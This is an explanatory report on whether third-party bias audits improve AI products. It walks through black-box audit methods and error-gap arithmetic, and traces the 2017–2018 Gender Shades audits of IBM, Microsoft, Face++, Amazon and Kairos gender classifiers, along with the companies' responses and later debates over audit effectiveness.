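# Do third-party bias audits improve the AI systems they audit?

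## What a bias audit measures and what counts as improvement

A bias audit tests whether an AI system works worse for some groups than for others. Face recognition software may confuse two Black women more often than two white men, a speech recogniser may transcribe some accents less accurately, and a program that ranks job applicants may pass over women. Companies seldom publish figures on these differences, so university researchers, journalists, civil rights groups, government laboratories and paid consultants measure them from outside. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) describes an early example from 2013, in which the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names and recorded the ads that Google AdSense showed with the results. Ads suggesting an arrest record appeared far more often for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones.

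The Gender Shades study of face-analysis products made third-party bias audits famous in 2018. Recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union require audits or related assessments (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). Many supporters hope that companies will fix products that get poor results in a public audit. The evidence on whether they do is hard to interpret without specifying what auditors measure and what "improve" means.

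### Who does the auditing

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, done to hold someone accountable. Independent means that the auditor is separate from the engineers who built the system, though both may work for the same company. The target must be concrete, usually a deployed product, so a paper about the fairness of a hypothetical algorithm does not count.

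In an internal audit, a company's own staff test its product. They can see the code and training data and talk to the people who can fix faults, but the public rarely learns what they found. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, mentions one exception: Amazon made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

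In a commissioned audit, a company hires an outside auditor, gives it some access, and often has a say in what is made public. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA and then put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

An uninvited external audit is done without a contract or the company's permission. The news organisation ProPublica did one when it showed that a risk score sold to courts wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Uninvited auditors can publish what they like, but they usually see no more of the system than a customer would, and Birhane and colleagues note that they are exposed to corporate retaliation. Some audits fall between the last two arrangements. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that companies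 choose to submit.

People in the field disagree over which of these count as "third-party". *Who Audits the Auditors?* reserves the term for auditors with no contractual tie to the company and calls hired auditors "second-party". Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe an older convention from other industries, in which a third-party auditor is someone engaged to do the audit, and journalists or academics who investigate without being asked are not auditors. When the hiring-software company pymetrics marketed a study as a third-party audit, researchers objected in an open letter that the company had paid for the study and that several pymetrics employees had co-written it.

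In the broad sense, a third-party audit is an assessment by anyone who neither builds nor operates the system, whether uninvited, invited or paid. This sense is more useful for studying whether outside scrutiny improves products, because it leaves open whether payment makes an audit less effective, which can then be tested against the evidence.

### A black-box audit, step by step

Most outsiders can carry out only a black-box audit, in which they see a system's inputs and outputs but not its code or training data. Suppose, for example, that a passport office uses commercial software to check the photographs in online applications, and the software rejects any photograph in which it classifies the eyes as closed.

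The auditor starts by choosing the product and a task narrow enough to have right answers. "Is this software fair?" is too vague to test, so the auditor might instead test whether the software can tell open eyes from closed ones.

Then the auditor builds a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known right answers. It might hold 1,000 photographs, 250 from each of four groups, that people have marked as eyes open or eyes closed. The auditor submits every photograph through the interface that paying customers use, records the answers and counts the mistakes.

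| Group (invented figures) | Photographs | Mistakes | Subgroup error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| Darker-skinned men | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 250 | 15 | 6% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 250 | 10 | 4% |

Subgroup error is the share of one group's cases that the system gets wrong. Overall, this software gets 10% of the photographs wrong. On a benchmark of the same size with 600 lighter-skinned men, 300 lighter-skinned women, 60 darker-skinned men and 40 darker-skinned women, the same software would make about 56 mistakes. Its overall error would be 5.6%, little more than half the original rate. The figure for darker-skinned women would also be less precise. A measured error of 20% has a margin of about 12 percentage points either way with 40 photographs, compared with about 5 with 250. Auditors therefore balance their test sets even when the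 system's users are not evenly split between groups.

Small choices in counting also affect an audit's result. When the software finds no face in a photograph and returns no answer, the auditor can count that as a mistake or leave the photograph out. Leaving it out makes the product look better than it is if the missed faces belong mostly to one group.

After the counting, some auditors send the company its results privately, allow a fixed time for a response and then publish, aاpractice borrowed from computer security. Auditors also decide which companies to name. Named companies are those whose products an audit publicly identifies, and unnamed companies are comparable firms that it did not include. The auditor can run the same test again months later. Each complete run is an audit round, and a later round with the same method is a repeat audit. If the companies could neither see the benchmark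 nor train on it between rounds, it is a hidden test set, and a better score is more likely to reflect a real improvement.

Feeds and advertising systems fit this scheme less neatly because they have no fixed set of cases. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes the usual substitute, in which the auditor writes scenarios for particular kinds of user, has bots or volunteers act them out on the platform, and records what the platform shows them. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) points out that such an audit is hard to repeat, because a second team cannot tell whether the algorithm changed or only the content did unless the first team released the items its bots encountered.

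A black-box audit, in which the auditor sees only the system's outputs, may measure a gap between groups nearly as well as an audit with deeper access, so long as the company does not tamper with the answers. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying gaps between two groups in their average predictions. They then trained neural networks to estimate each gap using between 4 and 100 queries, with access ranging from predictions alone to the classifier's internal layers. More queries and a larger estimating network helped more than deeper access did. The classifiers were toy systems with five input features, so the result may not carry over to large commercial products. In a second experiment, the task was to catch a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another, and there access to the internals was decisive.

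A bias audit is much better at detecting a disparity than at explaining its cause. Sweeney's test, for example, could not show whether someone had aimed the arrest ads at Black-sounding names or whether the system had learned the pattern from users' clicks.

### Gaps, percentages and ratios

The error gap is the highest subgroup error rate minus the lowest, in percentage points. For the passport software, it is 20 minus 4, or 16 points.

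Suppose the vendor announces "a 20 percent reduction in error for darker-skinned women". If that is a relative change, the error rate has fallen by a fifth, from 20% to 16%, and the software misjudges 40 of the 250 photographs instead of 50. If the vendor means percentage points, the error rate has fallen from 20% to zero. Reports on audits use both meanings, and readers can tell which is meant only from the before and after figures.

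The gap means little without the error rate for each subgroup. If a new version halves every group's error, to 10%, 5%, 3% and 2%, the gap also halves, from 16 points to 8, but the software is still five times as likely to fail a darker-skinned woman as a lighter-skinned man. General technical progress can therefore shrink the gap without anyone working on bias. A vendor could even close the gap by making the product worse for lighter-skinned men.

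For hiring software, auditors compare selection rates instead, because nobody knows whether an applicant who wasn't hired would have done the job well. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to an interview, the rates are 50% and 40%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8.

American employers have long compared this ratio with the four-fifths rule of thumb. The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, states in its guidelines on employee selection that federal enforcers will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not treat a rate above that as such evidence. The ratio in the example is exactly four-fifths. If one fewer woman had been selected, it would be 0.78.

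The guidelines also warn against reading too much into small numbers. With 100 applicants of each sex, a difference of ten points or more would turn up by chance about 15 times in 100 even if the software treated men and women alike. With 1,000 of each, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A higher ratio also doesn't mean that anyone is better off. If 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advance, cutting the number of men to 40 raises the ratio to 1.0 without advancing any more women.

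The rule's legal basis is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines containing the rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. By October a proposal to rescind the guidelines had reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Impact ratios can be calculated without the guidelines, and New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish them.

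### Five things that "improvement" can mean

Suppose the passport software's error rate for darker-skinned women falls from 20% to 8% when the auditor retests it on the same 1,000 photographs. A better score on the audited test is the narrowest kind of improvement. It is also the easiest to measure, and most repeat audits report it.

A better score on other tests is a stronger result. Another team might gather photographs from different countries, or from cheaper phone cameras, and find that the error rate is still 20%. The vendor has then overfitted to the audit, meaning that the software improved on the audited test but not on similar cases outside it. This can happen without cheating, for example if engineers add training pictures that happen to resemble the auditor's.

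Neither score measures what happens to applicants. Outcomes would improve if fewer darker-skinned women had good photographs rejected and their passports delayed. Better scores may not lead to this, for example if the passport office never installs the new version. Outcomes could also improve with no change in scores if clerks started reviewing every rejection by hand.

A fourth sense of improvement is a change in company practice. The vendor might start testing every release by subgroup, which could prevent faults that no outsider looks for, or it might only announce a set of principles. Outsiders can't easily see a company's practice, and the company has reason to describe it generously. This makes room for audit-washing, the use of an audit to make a system look acceptable without changing it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) warns that a badly designed audit can lend credibility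 to a dysfunctional system. A sound test method can also be used this way. Raji and colleagues cite the face recognition company Clearview AI, which advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties group's test method while it faced legal action over how it had collected its pictures of faces.

Finally, the company may withdraw the product. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that Twitter stopped using its automatic cropping algorithm for most image previews after complaints of bias. Withdrawal ends the software's errors, but it helps people only if the replacement treats them better. If a passport office goes back to using clerks, the clerks may be slower than the software, or biased in ways that nobody has measured.

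Researchers who study audits count different things as impact. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of journalists, law firms, regulators and others. They deliberately defined impact broadly, including even press coverage of a neglected harm. They still found that only some audits led to the accountability auditors sought, and that the effects of academic audits were often unclear when the studies were published.

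### How an audit might change a product

The simplest way an audit can improve a system is by alerting engineers to a fault they had missed. A company that tests its software mainly on pictures of its own customers may not know that it fails on pictures of other people, and may be glad to find out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives an example from safety testing, in which British and American government institutes found problems in new AI models and the developers dealt with them before release.

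Audits can also lead to improvement by putting pressure on companies. Bad publicity can damage a company's reputation with the public and its own staff. If an audit names several competitors, rivalry may motivate them more than shame, since no vendor wants to be the last with a poor score. Buyers can also require good audit results before they sign a contract. Brundage and colleagues, writing about the safety of the most advanced AI systems, expect government purchasing to reward companies that pass rigorous audits. A passport office could similarly require good results on subgroup error.

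Legal pressure comes from lawsuits and regulators, or from the fear of them. Birhane and colleagues credit the legal non-profit Foxglove with stopping the UK Home Office from using an algorithm to sort visa applications.

These routes would produce different patterns of improvement. If companies improve mainly because of rivalry and reputation, those named in an audit should improve more than those not named. If they improve mainly because engineers learn of a fault, the two groups may improve together, since an unnamed company can read the published audit and fix its own product. If a court order causes the change, the change may cover exactly what the order covers.

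An audit's effect is the difference between what happened to the system and what would have happened without the audit, known as the counterfactual. Researchers can't observe the counterfactual directly, so they estimate it, usually from similar products that no one audited.

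## The Gender Shades audit and its repeat in 2018

The best-known comparison of audited and unaudited products concerns software that guesses whether a face in a photograph is a man's or a woman's. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, a graduate student at Stanford, tested three companies' software in April and May 2017. The public learned the companies' names in February 2018. That August, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test on the same three products and on two that the first audit had not included.

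The project grew out of an art installation by Buolamwini, a display of coloured patterns that people controlled by moving their heads. The commercial face-tracking program behind it did not work reliably for darker-skinned users. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, her team had to rely on a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate it in public. She then ran her own portrait through four demonstrations of face-analysis software. Two found no face and two got her gender wrong, as she recalls in MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, a Q&A page about the project. Her face might have been an unusual case, so she needed to test many more faces.

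### A benchmark of parliamentarians

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first checked who appeared in the benchmarks that developers already used. In Adience, a gender classification benchmark, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. In IJB-A, which NIST had released as a geographically diverse set of faces, the share was 79.6%. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a product could misclassify all of them and still score above 95%.

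They therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and government websites post their portraits under licences that allow reuse. All six countries rank high for the share of women in parliament, and the African and Nordic populations are towards opposite ends of the range of skin tones. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

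Three people, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled the faces by gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to assess the risk of sunburn, and counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Because these groups are broad, a labeller who was one step out would usually still put the person in the right group. The researchers preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and because people whom Americans call Black have a wide range of skin tones.

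The labellers judged gender by names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. The benchmark has only two genders because the products gave only two answers. None of the vendors explained whether "male" and "female" referred to a person's sex or gender identity.

Gender classification is a narrower task than face recognition and does not try to identify anyone. Face recognition matches faces, either to check that two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks, or to search a collection for a particular face, as when police look through mugshots. Gender classification suited an audit because each answer is either right or wrong and a random guess has an even chance of being right. Amazon later based its main objection on this choice of task, and better gender classification does not guarantee better face matching.

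Buolamwini and Gebru chose Microsoft and IBM because both had large market shares and offered public demonstrations. Google had no public gender classifier at the time. The third product, Face++, came from the Chinese company Megvii. Earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian developers tended to work better on faces from their own region, and the researchers wanted to see whether gender classifiers followed the same pattern. For a master's thesis also titled "Gender Shades", Buolamwini (2017) had tested these three products and a classifier associated with the Adience benchmark. She did not test Amazon or Kairos, the two companies added in the second round, so neither has a score from 2017.

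### The first results

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's software misclassified 20.8% of them, Face++ 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%. No product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. IBM's software misclassified about 94 of some 270 darker-skinned women and about one of 385 lighter-skinned men. For women with the darkest skin, type VI, two of the products were wrong more than 46% of the time, only slightly better than random guessing.

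Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors. This disparity was hard to see in the overall scores. The products classified between 87.9% and 93.7% of all the faces correctly, which a vendor could have presented as good enough for sale.

Dark skin alone cannot explain the result, because Face++ misclassified only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, its lowest error rate for any group. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the products' training data may have lacked facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that are more common among darker-skinned people.

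Photo quality was another possible explanation. Nearly all the darker-skinned people in the benchmark sat in African parliaments, and the European portraits tended to be sharper, with less variation in pose. To check, Gender Shades analyzed South Africa separately. Its 437 portraits, of 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people, were comparable in resolution to the European ones. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, close to the rates in the full benchmark. Microsoft's software made no errors on the remaining South African faces. The lighter-skinned group is small, but poor photographs clearly weren't the main problem.

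If anything, the benchmark was easy, because official portraits show people facing the camera, usually in good light. The researchers expected higher error rates on everyday pictures.

In the first round, IBM's software gave a confidence score with each answer, which became important later. The scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. The auditors counted every answer, whatever its score. Counting only the high-confidence answers leaves out more of the darker-skinned women, and probably more of the mistakes.

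### Private notice, then publication

The Gender Shades auditors privately notified the companies before publishing their results. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes this procedure, called coordinated bias disclosure.

After documenting the fault, the auditors sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii on 19 December 2017. They removed the company names so that each company could prepare a response without learning which competitors were involved. (Buolamwini gives the date as 22 December on the question-and-answer page.) The results became public about seven weeks later, on 9 February 2018, when *Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy* (Lohr, 2018) reported them in the *New York Times*. The published paper named all three companies. A website and a video explained the findings to a general audience, and Buolamwini presented the study at an academic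 conference on 24 February.

As the last step of the procedure, Buolamwini posted the statements from IBM and Microsoft and linked to IBM's own results for its new software. A company that had started fixing its software could therefore get credit for it on the day the audit's findings came out.

Raji and Buolamwini thought naming several competitors was especially important. Customers and journalists can't press anonymous vendors for an answer, and naming only one vendor puts no pressure on its rivals. This is plausible, but the procedure combined private notice, press coverage and rivalry, so it's impossible to tell from this case which mattered most.

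### The second round

Raji, an engineering student at the University of Toronto, interned at the Media Lab in the summer of 2018 (Do, 2019). The second round, on 21 August 2018, used the same benchmark and nearly the same method, so a change in a score would, as far as possible, reflect a change in the product. Faces that a product failed to detect did not count as errors, so the figures cover only the faces that each product classified.

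Raji and Buolamwini write that they had not shared the benchmark publicly or with any company between the rounds. This seems to conflict with a footnote in the 2018 paper that offered the benchmark for download from the project's website. Either way, the paper described the benchmark well enough for IBM to assemble a similar one.

Raji and Buolamwini chose the two new companies deliberately rather than sampling the market at random. They added Kairos, a small American face recognition firm, because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, and Amazon after learning that it was promoting its Rekognition product to police forces.

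| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error gap, 2017 (points) | Error gap, 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 16.97% | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.52% | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.66% | not tested | 31.37% | not tested | 31.37 |
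| Kairos | not tested | 6.60% | not tested | 22.50% | not tested | 22.50 |

Raji and Buolamwini summarise the main result as a "17.7% - 30.4% reduction in error" for darker-skinned women. These figures are percentage points, and reading them as relative changes would badly understate the improvement. IBM's error rate fell by 17.7 points, from about 34.7% to 16.97%, which is a relative reduction of 51%. The relative reductions for Face++ and Microsoft were 88% and 93%. Of roughly 270 darker-skinned women, Microsoft's software misclassified about 56 in the first round and about four in the second.

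The three companies' gaps narrowed almost entirely because their products made fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women. The error rate for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell by up to 0.3 points, and it could hardly have fallen further. Each product's overall error rate also fell. At least on this test, the companies did not have to sacrifice accuracy for one group to improve it for another.

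Microsoft and Face++ had nearly closed their gaps, but IBM's software still misclassified one darker-skinned woman in six. All three companies' products were still least accurate for darker-skinned women.

Amazon's and Kairos's software performed much as the other three companies' had a year earlier. Both classified every lighter-skinned man correctly, but Amazon's misclassified about 85 of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's about 61. Buolamwini told the Associated Press that the auditors had not expected Amazon to be a year behind its rivals (O'Brien, 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*). Without scores from 2017, nobody can tell whether Amazon's and Kairos's software had stayed the same or improved from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge this but still conclude that the audit reduced disparities far more in the named products than in the others.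 The 2018 comparison is consistent with that conclusion but cannot establish it.

### What IBM, Microsoft, Megvii and Kairos did

IBM released a new version on 23 February 2018, 66 days after the private notice of 19 December 2017 and the day before Buolamwini's conference talk. Microsoft released its new version on 26 June, after 189 days, and Face++ on 27 June, after 190. Raji and Buolamwini's statement that all three companies updated their products "within 7 months" of the audit is correct only if the months are counted from the private notice, because the first test took place in April and May 2017, more than a year before the June releases.

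IBM responded the most quickly. Ruchir Puri, a senior IBM scientist, told the Associated Press that he had answered Buolamwini's email "pretty much right away". He said the new software used a different neural network and half a million training images with a more balanced mix of people. But IBM told the auditors that it had been working on the new version for nine months, so it would have started in the spring of 2017, well before they contacted the company. Puri told the MIT Media Lab that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", though IBM had chosen to test it against the questions she raised.

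In its written response to the study, quoted by Quartz, IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own imitation of the benchmark and called this a nearly tenfold improvement. Later, in August, the auditors measured 16.97%. The figures differ partly because IBM had counted only answers with a confidence above 99%.

The audit also influenced Diversity in Faces, a collection of a million face images that IBM released in early 2019 to help developers find and correct bias. Puri said that the relationship with Buolamwini had informed the work. The collection created a new privacy problem, because the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and the people in them had never agreed to be in a face recognition dataset.

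In a brief first reply, Microsoft told the auditors that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy and was investing in further research on bias. Gebru, one of the auditors, had joined Microsoft's research arm by the time the paper came out. In June 2018 Microsoft announced that its engineers had expanded and revised the training and test data, started collecting new data with particular attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. The engineers had drawn on advice from Microsoft's own fairness researchers, including about how to test products before release.

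The company said the changes had cut error rates for darker-skinned men and women by "up to 20 times". The repeat audit found a reduction of about 14 times for darker-skinned women. The two figures may cover different people and photographs, but the audit provided outside confirmation that the improvement was large.

Microsoft also created a committee on AI and ethics in March 2018, and IBM published principles on trust and transparency in May. These steps are weaker evidence of improvement than the new scores because they don't show whether either company began testing every release by skin type and gender.

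Megvii barely responded. Buolamwini had heard nothing from it by 6 February 2018, and it did not immediately answer questions from Quartz that month or from the Associated Press a year later. Yet the error rate of its Face++ product for darker-skinned women fell by 30.4 percentage points, more than that of either American product. Raji and Buolamwini searched only English-language blog posts and American media, so they may have missed statements in Chinese. Still, a company's public response is evidently a poor guide to how much its product improves.

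The chief executive of Kairos discussed Gender Shades in an article for the technology site TechCrunch, writing that he took the issue personally as a minority founder in the face recognition business. But six months after the audit became public, his company's software still misclassified more than a fifth of the darker-skinned women.

### Amazon's dispute with the auditors

Amazon was the only one of the five to attack the research. In January 2019, the day after the repeat audit became public, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, replied in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He called the findings misleading and made three main objections.

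Wood first objected that the auditors had tested the wrong feature. Rekognition had one feature for describing faces and another for matching them, with different technology and training data, and police used the matching feature to look for suspects. He was right that a gender classification score doesn't measure how often the software matches the wrong person. The auditors had invited this criticism by writing about "facial recognition products" when they had tested only gender classification. But his objection doesn't change the result for gender classification, which Amazon also sold.

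In April 2019 a group of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, a recent winner of the Turing Award, defended Buolamwini. They argued that bias in one kind of face software is a reason to worry about the other, especially when police use it, and called on Amazon to stop selling the software to police. Their argument is a good reason to test the matching feature, but it does not show what a test would find.

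Wood's second objection was that the auditors had not stated what confidence threshold they used. He pointed out that Amazon advised police to rely only on matches with a confidence of at least 99%. But the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition to search mugshots, told the news site Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a threshold, according to Biometric Update. An analyst at the office told the Associated Press that any bias in the software did not carry over into the office's work because a person made the final decision. Nobody in the dispute offered evidence on how well such human checks worked.

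Finally, Wood said that the auditors' August test had used an old version and that Amazon had significantly improved the software in November 2018. Amazon had then tested the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in gender classification accuracy between the groups. Amazon may well have narrowed its gap by then. The update also came after Buolamwini had emailed the company's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, the previous summer. But Wood gave no error rates, and Amazon had grouped people by ethnicity rather than skin type, so its result can't be compared directly with the auditors' figures.

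Amazon offered to work with researchers and with NIST on better tests. Wood explained that NIST could not take a copy of Rekognition into its laboratory because the software ran only on Amazon's cloud. He also wrote that the auditors had not accepted the company's offers to discuss the results. Buolamwini told the Associated Press that she hadn't expected Amazon to be "quite so hostile".

### What became of the products

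In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, written testimony to a US House committee in May 2019, Buolamwini (2019) urged Congress to stop police from adopting face recognition until it had put suitable rules in place. She argued that closing an error gap would not make every use acceptable, because accurate software could still support mass surveillance. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using the technology earlier that month.

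Congress passed no such moratorium, but the companies pulled back on their own in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon announced that police could not use its face recognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it.

Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) recounts both audits in explaining IBM's decision. Campaigners had used the audits as evidence. Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling the software to police cited Gender Shades in a letter, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. But the companies acted more than two years after the first audit became public and within weeks of Floyd's death. The timing suggests that the protests finally led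 them to act, and that the audits mattered mainly by giving critics a well-documented complaint.

Microsoft also later announced that it would retire gender classification in 2023, along with features that claimed to infer age and emotional state, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a retrospective from the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. Microsoft's classifier had the lowest error rate of the five in the repeat audit, so a failure to improve on the benchmark is very unlikely to have been the reason. The company had decided not to offer a general-purpose tool for guessing such things from a face, and an audit of accuracy cannot settle whether such a tool is worth offering.

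The Algorithmic Justice League no longer distributes the portraits in the original benchmark because European data protection law now covers many of them. For the fifth anniversary, it decided to release the products' original outputs from the first round instead. Researchers can use these to recheck that round's calculations, but they cannot get the photographs from the League to test a new product.

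Outsiders can no longer audit IBM's and Microsoft's gender classifiers. At most, they could still test the products of Amazon, Kairos and Megvii, and of those only Megvii's Face++ has scores from both audits.

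## Four views on whether audits improve systems

The products named in Gender Shades improved a great deal, but people who know the case well draw different lessons from it. Some think that publicly comparing rival products works and that auditors should do it more often. Others accept that the audit worked but doubt that the companies fixed much beyond the task it covered. Many researchers who study auditing think most audits will change little until auditors have better access to systems and someone can make companies act on the results. Think tanks and trade groups close to the industry point instead to how accurate the best face recognition has become, which suggests that gaps shrink as the technology improves, with or without audits.

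### Public comparison puts pressure on companies

Raji and Buolamwini argue that vendors have commercial reasons to keep their models and data private. Concern for its reputation, staff or legal position may push a vendor towards openness, but otherwise it has little reason to reveal that its product fails some groups. The pressure therefore has to come from outside, and they think an auditor applies it best by testing several rivals in the same way and naming them all. Once one company releases a better version, the others must match it or risk losing customers and attracting more criticism.

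Their argument also assumes that companies can fix the fault once they decide to. Raji and Buolamwini infer this from how quickly the three named companies' error gaps shrank. If each gap could fall by half or more in little over a year, lack of attention was probably a bigger obstacle than lack of know-how. On this view, an audit works by getting engineers to give a fixable problem higher priority.

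An audit's effect also depends on which product it tests. Gender Shades tested software that other developers build into their own apps. Raji and Buolamwini describe such software as a carrier of bias, because its errors reach the users of every app that relies on it. Improvements can reach those users too, as long as the developers switch to the new version.

This has become a common reading of the case. *Can AI be Auditable?* states that exposing the gap "pressured companies to act". In November 2026, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* also used face analysis as its example of public audits prompting improvements. Both papers rely on the original case, so they show how widely researchers accept the argument but add no new evidence for it.

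*Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people, including auditors, researchers, advocates and a few regulators, and 89% agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems in AI unless they face public pressure. The head of internal audit at one technology company told the researchers that press coverage was the best way to get an issue dealt with. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the consultancy ORCAA, thought that regulators and lawsuits could also provide leverage, but that for the time being auditors could rely only on the threat to a company's reputation, and only "sometimes".

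Birhane and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review of audits. Among academic audits, those that publicly called out a company and drew attention from news outlets, activists and regulators tended to bring the most observable changes. Journalists had the most impact of all the kinds of auditor they examined. The review would probably have missed a company that quietly fixed its product after reading an obscure paper.

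Evidence from outside AI partly supports this view. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food businesses complied better with safety rules after the authorities had to publish inspection results. But they also cite studies that found similar schemes ineffective, including one of restaurant grades in ten jurisdictions, where inspectors graded inconsistently and too generously. Publishing scores puts pressure on businesses only if the scores distinguish good performance from bad.

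### Companies fix what auditors test

In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues accept that a narrow, public audit can get results, but they worry that the narrowness that makes it effective also limits what it changes. An auditor chooses certain groups, tasks and companies, and those companies then concentrate their work on the chosen groups and tasks. Three of the paper's six authors, Raji, Gebru and Buolamwini, had worked on one or both of the Gender Shades audits.

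One tentative view is that outside audits may give companies a reason to improve their systems only on the tasks that have been publicly tested. This view is based partly on a new test with photographs of celebrities, in which Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap on gender classification but large gaps on guessing people's ages.

The same can happen with groups of people. An audit by skin type and gender draws attention to darker-skinned women, but a benchmark with only two genders cannot measure how a product treats people who fit neither label. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who could not start work because a face check had locked them out of their accounts. Improvement can also be uneven within a group. A vendor could raise its score for darker-skinned men by improving its system only for older ones, and an auditor who did not separate the results by age would miss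 the difference.

The benefits of audits are also probably concentrated in Western contexts, according to *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of colonial content on platforms such as YouTube. Its reasoning is that Western academics generally decide which biases to investigate, their categories may not suit other places, and companies have fixed some of the biases that auditors identified. The conclusion is an inference, and the study does not measure who benefited. Gender Shades is a partial exception, because nearly all its darker-skinned faces came from African parliaments.

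*Saving Face* argues that audits should cover more groups and tasks, and should also examine how a company built its product, including where it got its data and what tests it ran. The paper compares this with tax audits. In studies from Australia and Malaysia, organisations paid more of the tax they owed after auditors checked whether they followed a proper compliance process, instead of looking only at the accounts they submitted.

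A test of outputs, such as whether software recognises celebrities correctly, would not reveal whom the company had left off the list of people it taught the software to recognise. Microsoft and Clarifai, a smaller American vendor, both sold celebrity-recognition software. Raji and colleagues looked up the ethnicity of the people on each company's list. Of those they could match, about 74% were white on Clarifai's list, compared with 37% on Microsoft's.

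Some tasks may not be worth improving. Raji and colleagues argue that gender classification can harm transgender and non-binary people even when the software gives the answer its makers count as correct. An audit that leads companies to invest in gender classification may therefore misdirect their effort, even if the errors it measures become less common.

Publicity creates another difficulty, because companies can tune their products to a benchmark that auditors explain fully, but nobody can interpret the result if auditors explain too little. Companies can also make the next audit harder. Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall after appearing in the second Gender Shades audit, and IBM removed face recognition from its public interface in September 2019. Both steps may have kept some developers from using flawed software, but business customers could still have been using it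 where auditors could no longer test it.

*Saving Face* is addressed partly to legislators. Several bills in the United States and one in Britain proposed to restrict face recognition, and some of them treated a good audit result as grounds for approving a product or lifting a ban. The paper rejects this use of audits. It considers a bad result a reason to stop a product from going on sale, but calls a good one only "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over", since it shows that the company avoided one known fault.

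### Audits need access, independence and consequences

Most audits don't attract the attention that Gender Shades did, so researchers who study auditing as a whole ask what an ordinary auditor needs to bring about change. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues looked at audits in other fields, including company accounts, nursing homes and car emissions. They concluded that an audit's results depend on who chooses the target and scope, how independent the auditor is, what the auditor can see, what professional standards apply and what happens after the audit.

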